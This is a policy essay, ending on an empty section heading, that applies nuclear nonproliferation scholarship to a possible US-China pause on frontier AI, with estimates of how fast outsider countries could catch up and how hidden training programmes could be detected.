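Some scholars describe the NPT as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else, while others see it as a grand bargain in which states gave up the bomb in exchange for benefits. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman combine the two views in a game-theoretic model. In the model, most states will do without nuclear weapons if they get something in return and expect others to do without them too. A few want the weapons regardless. The superpowers have to coerce those few, because otherwise the rest may lose their reason to comply. But coercion takes considerable resources, so the superpowers can manage it only if most states comply voluntarily.

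Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 countries could build nuclear weapons, stopping all of them is worth 15 to each superpower, and coercing one country costs 5. If 16 countries comply voluntarily, coercing the other four costs 20. Neither superpower would do this alone, because it would gain only 15, but if they split the cost equally, each comes out ahead by 5. If ten countries needed coercion, the cost would be 50, more than the 30 that success is worth to both superpowers together.

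Sharing the burden was only one reason to collude. Each superpower also needed to know that the other would not exploit its restraint by arming its own allies. Until well into the 1960s, both saw advantages in letting selected allies have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers changed their minds after seeing how France and China behaved once they had the bomb. From then on, neither superpower tried to win over a would-be nuclear state by offering it help. Coe and Vaynman's data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it supported their model's predictions. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had cast doubt on.

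The historian Leopoldo Nuti gives a different explanation in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017). He argues that once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, sharing nuclear weapons with allies became too risky for Washington, and both sides wanted to stabilise Europe. Moscow's main concern was West Germany. One Soviet diplomat said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but that a West German one could start a third world war. In Nuti's view, the superpowers were already coming to accept the status quo, and nonproliferation was partly a by-product. Another reviewer, Elisabeth Roehrlich, asks how earlier cooperation fits Coe and Vaynman's account, since the superpowers had helped create the International Atomic Energy Agency by 1957 and agreed a partial test ban in 1963.

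Research discussed by Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), in *Forum, No. 8*, also casts doubt on the grand bargain. It suggests that the treaty's promise of civilian nuclear help required little of the United States, because Washington was continuing its existing policy. Gavin also doubts that either superpower took its promises on technology and disarmament very seriously. These doubts suggest that other tools, such as sanctions and military protection, mattered more, but they don't refute the model, since a benefit that is easy to provide can still be worth having.

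If Coe and Vaynman are right about motives, the United States and China might start to collude after an ally with powerful AI became hard to control. If Nuti is right, they would first have to feel vulnerable to each other, and each might then enforce the agreement only against the outsiders it feared most.

### Threats and bribes

Even willing superpowers had to decide how much to offer each country. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models this as a contract. Each non-nuclear state faces a local rival in a prisoner's dilemma. If it arms alone, it gains z − c, where z measures the intensity of the rivalry and c is the cost of the weapons. The nuclear states offer it a payment a for disarming and threaten a sanction d if it stays out of the treaty. It joins if

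a + d ≥ z − c.

Suppose three states would gain 1, 3 and 10 by arming alone, and initially face no sanction. A single offer that satisfied all three would have to give each of them 10, or 30 in total. The nuclear states would give up much less by offering everyone 1 through the treaty and the second state another 2 in a private deal. If stopping the third state is worth less than 10 to them, they leave it out. They may still punish it, because a credible sanction reduces what they must offer everyone else. A sanction of 1 would reduce the offers to the first two states to 0 and 2.

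A state that joins may still cheat. If the nuclear states catch cheating half the time, and a state that cheats undetected keeps its payment, Verdier's assumptions imply that the payment and the penalty for cheating must together be worth twice the gain from arming. For the second state, that total is 6 instead of 3.

Mexico, Peru and Senegal were quick to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave them access to nuclear fuel for research reactors. South Korea needed more persuasion. When it announced that it would buy a French plant that could separate plutonium for bombs, the United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promised to keep American troops in South Korea. South Korea gave up the purchase. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty.

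An AI club could use the same mix. Access to permitted AI systems might be enough for most countries, but a country that feared a neighbour's AI would also want a security guarantee. Verdier's model shows how a united club could keep outsiders from arming while conceding as little as possible. But because it treats the nuclear states as a single player, it leaves out the risk that one member offers a country more than the other does to win its friendship.

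### When suppliers compete

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) divides the nuclear market into suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to restrict what suppliers sell. Suppliers compete for market share, so when there are many of them, a buyer can play them off against one another to get a lower price and looser conditions on how it uses the technology. A supplier that insists on strict safeguards loses the sale to one that doesn't. A cartel of suppliers removes this pressure, but the great powers can organise one only if they are not too hostile to each other.

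Proliferation counts fit Gheorghe's theory, which predicts that nuclear weapons spread most easily when there are several great powers, less easily when there are two, and least easily when there is only one.

| Period | Great powers | States that acquired nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, intensely hostile | 7 |
| 1975–90 | Two, on better terms | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 (and one state gave them up) |

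These counts are weaker evidence for a club of two than they first appear. The seven new nuclear states in the first period include the United States and the Soviet Union. Excluding those two, a new nuclear state appeared about every six years in the first period and every eight years in the second. The rate fell more sharply after 1990, when the United States was the only superpower. *A subtle call to greatness* likewise argues that states holding out against the NPT could evade pressure while there were two superpowers, and that a single superpower could enforce the rules more firmly. But many more countries had the industry to build a bomb in 1980 than in 1950, so even a steady rate may have been an achievement. With so few cases, nobody can separate these effects with much confidence.

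The supplier cartel soon needed more than two members. According to Verdier, the United States and the Soviet Union were almost the only sources of nuclear fuel until 1977, and they used that position to close a loophole that had let states outside the NPT buy fuel under weaker inspections. But other countries sold reactors and plutonium plants. After India's 1974 test, the two superpowers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group with Britain, West Germany, Japan, Canada and France, even though France had not signed the NPT.

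The United States and China also supply chips, data centres and AI models. If they competed to sell these to third countries during a pause, a buyer could ask each for better terms than the other offered, including fewer checks on what the buyer trained. An agreement that limited only the two countries' own systems would allow this competition, and might intensify it for the same reasons that firms in a cartel compete harder on whatever their agreement leaves out.

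Cooperation between great powers can also decay. Petrovics (2026) writes that Russia and China once supported sanctions against would-be nuclear states but now obstruct them.

### Violations that an enforcer hides

An enforcer that discovers a violation must decide whether to publicise it. Publicity helps it organise punishment and reassures other states that it will catch cheats. But it also alerts those states that a rival may soon be armed and that violations are more common than they had thought. Kaplow (2014) makes the related argument that states become more likely to comply as years pass with few violations, and more likely to cheat when violations are widespread.

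Political scientists have modelled the choice to expose or hide a violation as a game between an enforcer, a violator and a third state that does not know about the violation. The enforcer publishes what it knows if exposure would make the violator back down, or if the third state would comply anyway. It hides the violation only when it can't reverse it and expects the third state to respond to exposure by breaking the rules too. Declassified American documents fit this pattern. US leaders tended to conceal what they knew about a nuclear programme when they thought it was too late to stop and likely to set off others. But concealment leads states to suspect hidden violations, which weakens their confidence in the whole regime.

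Silence can also help an enforcer reverse a violation. *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021) argues that a government caught building weapons is more likely to stop if it can deny that it started, because it avoids the embarrassment of backing down. Nuclear technology makes such denials possible because it has civilian uses. AI has even more civilian uses, so an outside government could turn a forbidden training run into an ordinary commercial project without admitting anything. The drawback is that inspectors would never learn how far the project had gone.

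In a two-member club, secrecy of this kind could damage the members' trust in each other. In the earlier extension of Gan's model, cooperation could last only until about month 8 if an outside programme was dangerous only while the members held back. Suppose the United States discovered such a programme in month 10 and could not stop it. Telling China might end the agreement. Staying silent would preserve it for a while, but would also give the United States time to prepare its own breakout, and if China found out later, it would probably assume the United States had been doing so. The members could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance to share what they learn about outsiders, although their intelligence agencies would resist revealing their sources.

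### The countries that got in

Eight countries have built nuclear weapons since the two superpowers did. The starting dates below are approximate, because governments rarely announce a decision to build a bomb.

| Country | Programme began | First bomb | Part played by a superpower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Had worked with the United States during the war |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | Little direct help |
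| China | 1955 | 1964 | Soviet help until about 1960 |
| Israel | 1957 | About 1967 | United States accepted an undeclared arsenal |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | Soviet Union did not criticise the test |
| South Africa | 1974 | About 1979 | United States settled for no testing |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Mid-1980s | United States set its objections aside |
| North Korea | About 1980 | 2006 | Lost its Soviet security guarantee in 1991 |

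Successful nuclear weapons programs took about 5 to 26 years, with a median of about 10. Five of them succeeded after the official club of nuclear states had closed, and in four of those five cases a superpower came to tolerate the result.

The United States tried and failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons, then asked each of them not to test a weapon or declare that it had one. Rabinowitz and Miller think these deals continued its nonproliferation policy, since an open test might have led neighbouring states to arm. Nuti thinks they show that Washington put Cold War priorities ahead of nonproliferation. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help, and Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being."

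The Soviet Union behaved similarly towards India. In the late 1960s it resented Indian criticism of the NPT, which might have encouraged West Germany to stay out. By 1974 West Germany had accepted the treaty and India was useful against China, so Moscow kept quiet about India's nuclear test.

Friendship with a superpower did not always protect a nuclear programme. The United States stopped the programmes of South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it. An alliance gives the stronger partner more to withhold while a programme is young, but also more to lose by punishing a programme that has succeeded. The United States and China would probably have their best chance of stopping a friendly country early, before its AI became useful to one of them.

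Successful entrants could also win acceptance. The Nuclear Suppliers Group barred India from buying sensitive technology for decades, then granted it an exemption in 2008. An outsider considering a frontier AI programme could conclude that the agreement's members would eventually accept its programme too.

Five entrants in about 60 years is a good record for nuclear weapons. At the same rate, a five-year pause in frontier AI would have about a one in three chance of at least one entrant. The nuclear regime survived each failure, partly because a new nuclear state has only a few weapons and other states can deter it from using them. If a single outside programme that exceeds the ceiling could cause a catastrophe, the US and China would need a much better record than the superpowers had with nuclear weapons.

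### A wider cartel for AI

In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe conclude that two powers would not be enough to govern AI, because more countries already have significant AI capabilities than had nuclear ones when the superpowers began to collude, and private companies may influence its spread as much as governments do. They also doubt that a single dominant country could impose the rules, because AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialised factories. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which kept producing competitive models despite American limits on chip sales.

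Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments can deliberately make military technology look different from civilian technology. In the 1960s, American and Soviet nuclear missiles and space rockets looked much alike on the ground. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets still stood in the open, so observers could easily tell them apart. The wider cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose is meant to keep military AI recognisable too. Members would audit one another's military systems, and outsiders that wanted advanced military AI or security guarantees would have to follow the same standards.

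Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because being excluded from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also offer help that firms can't provide themselves, as customs agencies do in the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds across 86 countries.

Vaynman and Volpe's condition that secret leads be small and short-lived means that the first country to build AGI must not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. They add that blurring the line between civilian and military systems must not bring a large or lasting advantage either, and that the rules must not expose company secrets that would weaken a member's wider position. If these conditions fail, they think the temptation to cheat could be too strong for anyone to agree in the first place. A wider cartel would therefore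 not solve the problem of a decisive breakout.

The purposes also differ, since a cartel that labels military AI would let its members keep advancing, whereas a two-member club is supposed to stop them. Vaynman and Volpe's judgment that two powers are too few doesn't necessarily apply to such a club, because a limit on frontier AI has to bind only those who could reach it.

### Chips, copying and companies

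There is a reasonable case for starting with only the United States and China. A smaller group is easier to hold together, and the nuclear regime also grew from a bilateral deal. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) describes how Washington and Moscow settled the treaty's two central articles between themselves. The seven-member nuclear suppliers' group formed only after the superpowers had agreed on the aim.

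The DeepSeek example is also weaker evidence against a two-member club than against restrictions by the United States alone. It shows that the United States could not hold back the second-strongest AI power by itself, but in a two-member club China would help enforce the limits. Gheorghe's argument implies that China's membership would be especially valuable, because an excluded China could supply every country that Washington refused.

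How well two members could exclude others depends first on materials. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are slow and expensive to make, and for a time the superpowers controlled most of the world's nuclear fuel. Advanced chips are a choke point for frontier AI, though a limited one in DeepSeek's case, but the United States and China do not control the whole supply. The most advanced chip factories are mainly in Taiwan and South Korea, and a Dutch company makes the machines they depend on. The United States would have to persuade these allies to cooperate, much as it had to negotiate with its NATO partners while negotiating with Moscow.

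Copying is the greater difficulty. A state that knows how a bomb works still needs the material for one, and even states that received foreign help took years to build the necessary plants. A thief could copy a trained AI model in hours and run it on chips already in use. Going past the ceiling would still take a great deal of computing power, so chip controls could help, but the thief would start from the ceiling instead of years below it. A typical nuclear entrant also needed ten years, which gave the superpowers time to discover the programme, argue about it, and try bribes and then threats. If an AI follower needed only months, the members would have to agree on their response before they found a violation.

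The role of private companies is a weaker argument for adding more countries. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and their governments could require licences for large training runs without making the companies parties to the agreement. The harder cases are chip makers, cloud providers and laboratories in other countries that neither government can license directly.

Adding the countries where those companies are based would close gaps but make the agreement harder to keep. In the earlier model of firms that compete on price, expanding from two equal members to seven, the original size of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, raises the required discount factor from 0.50 to 0.86. The United States and China could avoid some of this difficulty by asking less of the additional countries. A chip-making country that promised only not to sell to outsiders would gain much less by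 cheating than a country holding back its own frontier AI.

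## Measurements of how fast outsiders could catch up

An AI entrant would probably need much less time than the ten years a nuclear entrant typically took, because it could copy more and because the frontier would stop advancing once the United States and China paused.

### Who has the computing power

Countries other than the United States and China have few AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a set of estimates based partly on customs records, 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves 18 percent for everyone else. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, and some of their data centres are abroad, so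 governments and firms from other countries control less than 18 percent.

China's share of computing power is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives China 15 percent of frontier computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that counts of verified Chinese systems are lower bounds, because China discloses little about its data centres. The future balance depends heavily on American policy. In the scenarios of Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the United States has 3 to 17 times as much computing power in 2030 as Chinese firms can use.

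Outsiders are less short of data-centre power and researchers. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) cites figures that put 30 percent of the world's data-centre electricity use outside the United States and China in 2024. It also cites a Carnegie Endowment study of more than 10,000 people whose work appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. A quarter of them worked for employers outside the two countries.

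### Two different gaps

Most published measurements of catching up compare China with the United States. Both would be parties to the agreement, so these measurements can mislead readers who want to know how fast other countries could catch up.

Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one capability index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The lag may have been shorter in 2026. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are mostly Chinese, and Epoch AI finds that they have trailed the best closed models by four months since January. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla. Graylin puts the gap between the two countries at two to three months, but *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall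 behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it could grow to nine.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace an 8-point rise takes nearly seven months. Gan's assumption of a six-month gap is reasonable on either measure.

There is less evidence on outsiders. The French company Mistral AI is one of the strongest independent developers outside the United States and China. Its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 134.9, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of the previous October. By then, OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 and the best Chinese models about 139. At the frontier's usual pace of improvement, Mistral was about ten months behind the United States and four months behind China. The margin of error on its score is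 wide, and the comparison is 18 months old. The French lag may have grown because the American share of computing power has grown.

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, and Epoch has credited several of those models to both Britain and the United States. Britain therefore has people who know how to train a frontier system, although they work for an American company.

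### Copying models

An outsider can use a model that it could not have built. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted its weights 11 days later. In Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire calls it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one. On Moonshot's own choice of tests, it beat Claude Fable 5, a leading American model, on 12 of 35, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

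Developers can also build on downloaded weights, which saves them most of the cost of training. The American company Cursor said it had trained its own advanced coding model, but Graylin recounts that it had adapted Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model.

The members could close most of this channel by banning new releases, because they produce the best open-weight models, but they could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. If releases continued until the day of the pause, outsiders would start about 8 points behind. If the members banned new releases a year earlier and the frontier kept rising by 14 points a year, outsiders would start 22 points behind. Such a ban would hurt Chinese companies considerably, since many of them win users abroad by releasing free models.

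Distillation is a slower kind of copying, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a stronger one. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) notes that OpenAI claimed DeepSeek had done this with one of OpenAI's models but published no evidence. Newer evidence suggests that distillation matters and that companies can limit it. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 and missed the date. One of the anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation.

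During a pause the stronger model would stop improving, so distillation could bring an outsider close to its level but not past it. The members could also limit who uses their best systems, since more access would give an outsider more answers to train on. But that would conflict with Plan A and similar proposals, which offer other countries access to AI in return for staying out.

### Doing more with less

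The computing power needed to reach a given capability falls over time, and some comparisons make the fall look very large. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot used about 1/86 as many to train Kimi K2.5 half a year later, and the two models have almost the same score.

Most of this 86-fold difference probably reflects differences between developers rather than six months of progress, because nearly the same ratio separated two models released a month apart. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and xAI released Grok 3 that February. R1 scored slightly higher with about 1/88 of the training compute. Some of these estimates are speculative, and if OpenAI is right about distillation, DeepSeek needed less compute partly because it drew on American work.

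Comparing one developer's models over time is more informative. DeepSeek used almost the same computing power to train R1 in January 2025 and V3.2 in December 2025, but V3.2 scored 5.3 points higher. That is about 6 points a year, just over 40% of the frontier's pace. A capable outsider that got no more chips might improve at a similar rate, although DeepSeek could still learn from advancing American models during that year.

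In a more recent example, Z.AI says its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, matches models with two to three trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Gains of this kind might slow during a pause, because developers find many of their improvements while training larger systems, and the leaders would have stopped doing that. But chips would be scarcer, so researchers would have more reason to use them efficiently, and they would have AI systems to help. If the pause began once AI had reached the level of top human experts, as in Plan A, an outsider with access to those systems could have them look for ways to use fewer chips.

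### Papers and people

Published research makes these savings available to everyone. Graylin notes that Chinese laboratories usually release detailed technical papers with each major model, and that researchers in China write more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. The two governments could require secrecy for methods that matter at the frontier. Plan A would instead have them publish these methods, which would make cheating harder to hide but would also teach the methods to outsiders.

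Staff who move abroad take knowledge that isn't in published papers, such as which experiments failed. More might move during a pause, because some of the people who build frontier systems would have to find other work, and a foreign programme could let them continue their old work. China could restrict travel more easily than the United States could. But migration isn't essential. More than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's breakthrough had never left China to study or work, according to a Stanford analysis cited by TIME. Other countries with good universities might also train most of the people they need.

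Gan's diffusion rate combines all this copying and learning, but the differences between the channels matter to a club. Copied weights and distilled answers only let an outsider match the members' progress, while chips, efficient methods and experienced staff can help it move ahead of them.

### The catch-up arithmetic

Suppose the members freeze the frontier, and an outsider has 1/K of the computing power used there. Each year its computing power grows by a factor g, and better methods let it do e times as much with each unit. It catches up after

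t = ln K / ln(g × e) years.

If K is 100, computing power doubles each year and efficiency triples, the time to catch up is ln 100 / ln 6, or about 2.6 years. This result depends heavily on the tripling, which is an assumption.

| Yearly growth in outsider's compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 3× | 1.1 years | 2.3 years | 3.4 years |
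| 2× | 3× | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 2× | 1.5× | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| None | 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| None | 1.5× | 5.7 | 11.4 | 17.0 |

The first row uses the current growth rate of the world market. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. An outsider that started with a hundredfold disadvantage and whose supply kept up with that market would catch up in 2.3 years.

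If efficiency kept tripling every year, this outsider would reach the ceiling in 4.2 years even with no new chips, before the end of Plan A's intended five-year pause. To keep it below the ceiling for all five years, the members would have to hold its combined growth, g × e, under a factor of about 2.5 a year, which would require efficiency gains to slow as well. If efficiency tripled in the first year and then grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, an outsider whose computing power still doubled each year would reach the ceiling in 3.6 years.

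The value of K depends on who the outsider is. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's stock of AI computing power in May 2026 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's standard AI chips. Suppose a leading American developer uses a tenth of the American share, or 1.4 million. An outsider with 1/100 of that would have about 14,000, which is within reach of a single company. A country or coalition with a tenth of all the computing power outside the two members would have 360,000, giving it a K of about 4. In the doubling-and-tripling case, it would catch up in about nine months if it could use all its chips for one project.

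The capability index gives a rough check. The lower pace below is 6 points a year, which DeepSeek achieved with almost no extra computing power, and the higher one is 14 points a year, the pace of the frontier.

| Outsider's starting point | Points behind | Time to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, released until the pause | 8 | 7 to 16 months |
| Mistral's position in May 2025 | 12 | 10 months to 2 years |
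| Best open-weight model, releases banned a year before | 22 | 1.6 to 3.6 years |

Both methods ignore failed training runs, the time needed to build data centres and the skill of the team, all of which could make an outsider slower. They also measure only the time to reach the ceiling. If an outsider needed ten times as much effective computing power to get dangerously far beyond it, that would take another 1.3 years at the rate of six times a year, and the outsider would have no stronger model left to copy.

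### Suppliers outside the club

An outsider couldn't easily make its own chips. China has spent years trying, yet Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei couldn't get foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. Throughout a pause, nearly everyone else would have to buy, rent or smuggle chips.

The club could therefore block entry at the suppliers, but it doesn't contain most of them.

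| Needed for advanced AI chips | Where the main suppliers are |
|---|---|
| Design | United States |
| Manufacture and packaging | Taiwan |
| Machines for printing the finest circuits | Netherlands |
| Memory | Mostly South Korea |
| Specialised materials | Japan |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, although it has begun production in the United States. 何 notes that nearly all of these chips are also packaged in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. An unsigned analysis by closelooknet (2026), a weaker source, puts South Korea's share of the market for working memory chips at 70 percent and describes Japan as the supplier of critical materials.

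The United States has some leverage over all these countries through its alliances and American designs, software and parts. China has much less, and Epoch estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

Persuading suppliers would be harder during a pause than it is now. If the members stopped building frontier systems and limited their own chips, TSMC and the South Korean memory makers would lose sales to their biggest customers just as outsiders wanted to buy. Graylin says current controls have already alienated allied chip companies whose markets are shrinking. In November 2026, as the United States restricted Chinese firms' use of American chips abroad, data-centre owners in Asia began looking for American customers to replace them, according to a headline in The Business Times. A club would probably have to compensate suppliers or give their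 governments a say in the agreement.

These governments, whose consent the club most needs, are also among its likeliest rivals. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands together control much of what an AI programme needs, and with a few partners they could supply their own. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some technological independence.

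Smuggling would weaken the barrier even if every government agreed. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power. Epoch AI says this is somewhat higher than other estimates but compatible with them. The outsider with 1/100 of a leading developer's computing power would need about 2 percent of the smuggled amount. A coalition with 360,000 H100-equivalents would need more than half, which would be difficult to acquire secretly.

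Electricity and money are lower barriers. A site with 14,000 H100-equivalents would use about 20 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling, and many existing data centres use more. American technology firms have committed over $800 billion a year to AI, by Graylin's figures. Nobody outside the two countries could match that spending in a race, but matching a frozen model would cost much less. One of Nvidia's newest chips rented for about $7.19 an hour in late November 2026. At that price, if each chip sustained 40 percent of its peak speed, the final training run would cost about $13 million for a model like Kimi K2.5 and $1.1 billion for one like Grok 4. Experiments and staff would cost extra, and a frontier model frozen in 2035 would have used far more computing power than either. A rich government could probably still pay if someone would rent it the chips.

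### Two countries or many

Many observers think only the United States and China will matter for some years. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier, all in those two countries, and argues that this makes an agreement feasible now, but warns that open-weight models are closing this window. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from stricter controls on its Chinese competitors, argues that tighter chip limits and less distillation could give democracies a commanding lead over China by 2028. If China can fall that far behind, so can countries with fewer chips and smaller AI industries.

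Graylin expects software leads to disappear quickly. Small models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which run on a phone, now perform about as well as frontier models did a year earlier, and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. But most of Graylin's examples are of China catching up. They show how fast a country with a large AI industry and many researchers can do so, and are little help in estimating how fast France or South Korea could.

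The first view is more convincing while the race continues. If everyone's computing power grows 2.5 times a year and everyone learns the same methods, an outsider with 1/100 of the leader's computing power still has 1/100 of it five years later. In a pause, the leader stops growing, so an outsider that keeps growing can catch up. Governments that judged outsiders by their position during the race could repeat the mistake of the vitamin C cartel, which assumed that Chinese output would stop growing.

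On current evidence, a serious outside programme would probably reach a frozen frontier in one to four years. The lower end is more likely if open-weight releases continue until the pause and suppliers keep selling chips. To delay entry beyond five years, the members would have to end those releases well in advance, which is within their control. They would also need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to agree to refuse sales, and efficiency gains to slow, neither of which they control.

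## What each side could detect and how the two governments have behaved

Both governments would want to detect an outside programme, but if one of them attempted a breakout, only the other would want to detect it. In Gan's model, a pause can begin only if monitoring would expose a secret programme about once every 31 months on average. After two years, when the response window is shorter, the rate would have to be once every 15 months.

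Those figures are requirements. Since no such agreement exists, nobody has measured how quickly inspectors would find a hidden programme or how often they would wrongly accuse a country. Estimates exist only for parts of the task, mainly counting chips.

### Counting chips

The AI Futures Project expects sales records and electricity use to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent would be 300,000 of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in May 2026. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40 percent of peak speed these chips could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about seven weeks. Monitoring at Gan's starting rate would have a 5 percent chance of exposing the project in that time. The chance would be higher if inspectors could also detect the months of preparation beforehand.

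Today's counts are much less accurate than 98.5 percent. Published estimates of China's stock range from about 1 million to 3 million H100-equivalents. That gap is several times larger than the hidden stock in the example, though the estimates don't all measure the same thing.

The same percentage error would also hide more chips in the United States than in China. If auditors could account for each country's chips to within 2 percent, an American stock of about 14 million could conceal 280,000 chips, while a Chinese stock of 2 million could conceal only 40,000. China would therefore need a more exact audit of American chips than the United States would need of Chinese ones. China would start with an advantage, though, since American technology companies publish accounts while China discloses little about its data centres.

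China's chips may become harder to count as it makes more of them at home, because those chips don't appear in foreign companies' sales records. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind.

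### Finding data centres

A cluster of 300,000 H100-equivalents would use about 420 megawatts. It would need large buildings, a substation and rows of cooling equipment, all visible in satellite images. Epoch AI already uses building permits and satellite images to estimate the power of large data centres. If a government split the cluster among 20 sites, each would use only 21 megawatts and look like an ordinary commercial data centre. Training across distant sites is slower, but a government that wanted secrecy might accept the delay.

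Searching for small sites produces many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 sites big enough to hide part of a cluster and uses ten of them to do so. If a survey of images and power use flagged 90 percent of those ten and 5 percent of the rest, it would flag nine sites correctly and about 50 wrongly. Inspectors could visit all 59, unless some were military bases that the country would not open.

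Neither images nor power use would reveal what the chips were doing. A company could switch a declared data centre from serving customers to forbidden training, and it would look the same from above.

### Checking what the chips do

Audits address this problem by having a developer record every computing job and an auditor rerun a random sample to see whether the results match. If 2 percent of the recorded work is fake, rerunning 100 pieces gives an 87 percent chance of finding at least one fake. But audits cover only the chips that the country has declared, and they work only if the record can't be altered afterwards.

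A trusted server could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. This check would expose a chip sold to Malaysia and moved to Beijing, but it would not detect a forbidden job running on a chip in a declared Chinese data centre. Many existing chips also have no secure way to reply.

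*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes combining several largely independent methods, including features built into chips, devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. Even five weak methods, each exposing a secret programme once in 100 months, would together provide 0.05 findings a month, enough to sustain Gan's agreement until about month 16. The total would be much lower if the same deception defeated several of them.

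### Better methods and fewer people

Better algorithms are probably the hardest advance to detect, because a researcher can develop many of them with modest equipment and store them in a small file. They also shrink the physical traces that inspectors look for. The table shows how many H100-equivalents and how much power it would take to repeat the seven-week training run above as methods improve.

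| Years of improvement | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 (420 MW) | 300,000 (420 MW) |
| 1 | 100,000 (140 MW) | 200,000 (280 MW) |
| 2 | 33,000 (47 MW) | 133,000 (187 MW) |
| 3 | 11,000 (16 MW) | 89,000 (124 MW) |

At the faster rate of improvement, a project that first needed one of the world's larger data centres would fit in an ordinary one after three years. An agreement that covered only large sites would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would add more innocent sites to check.

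People who know about a secret project may expose it even if its buildings don't. If 500 people knew and each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of exposing the project in a given month, the rate of exposure would be about 0.05 a month, above the 0.032 that Gan's agreement needs at the start. If AI systems did most of the research and only 50 people knew, the rate would fall to 0.005. Intelligence from human sources could therefore get weaker as the AI systems became more dangerous.

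### Models inside companies

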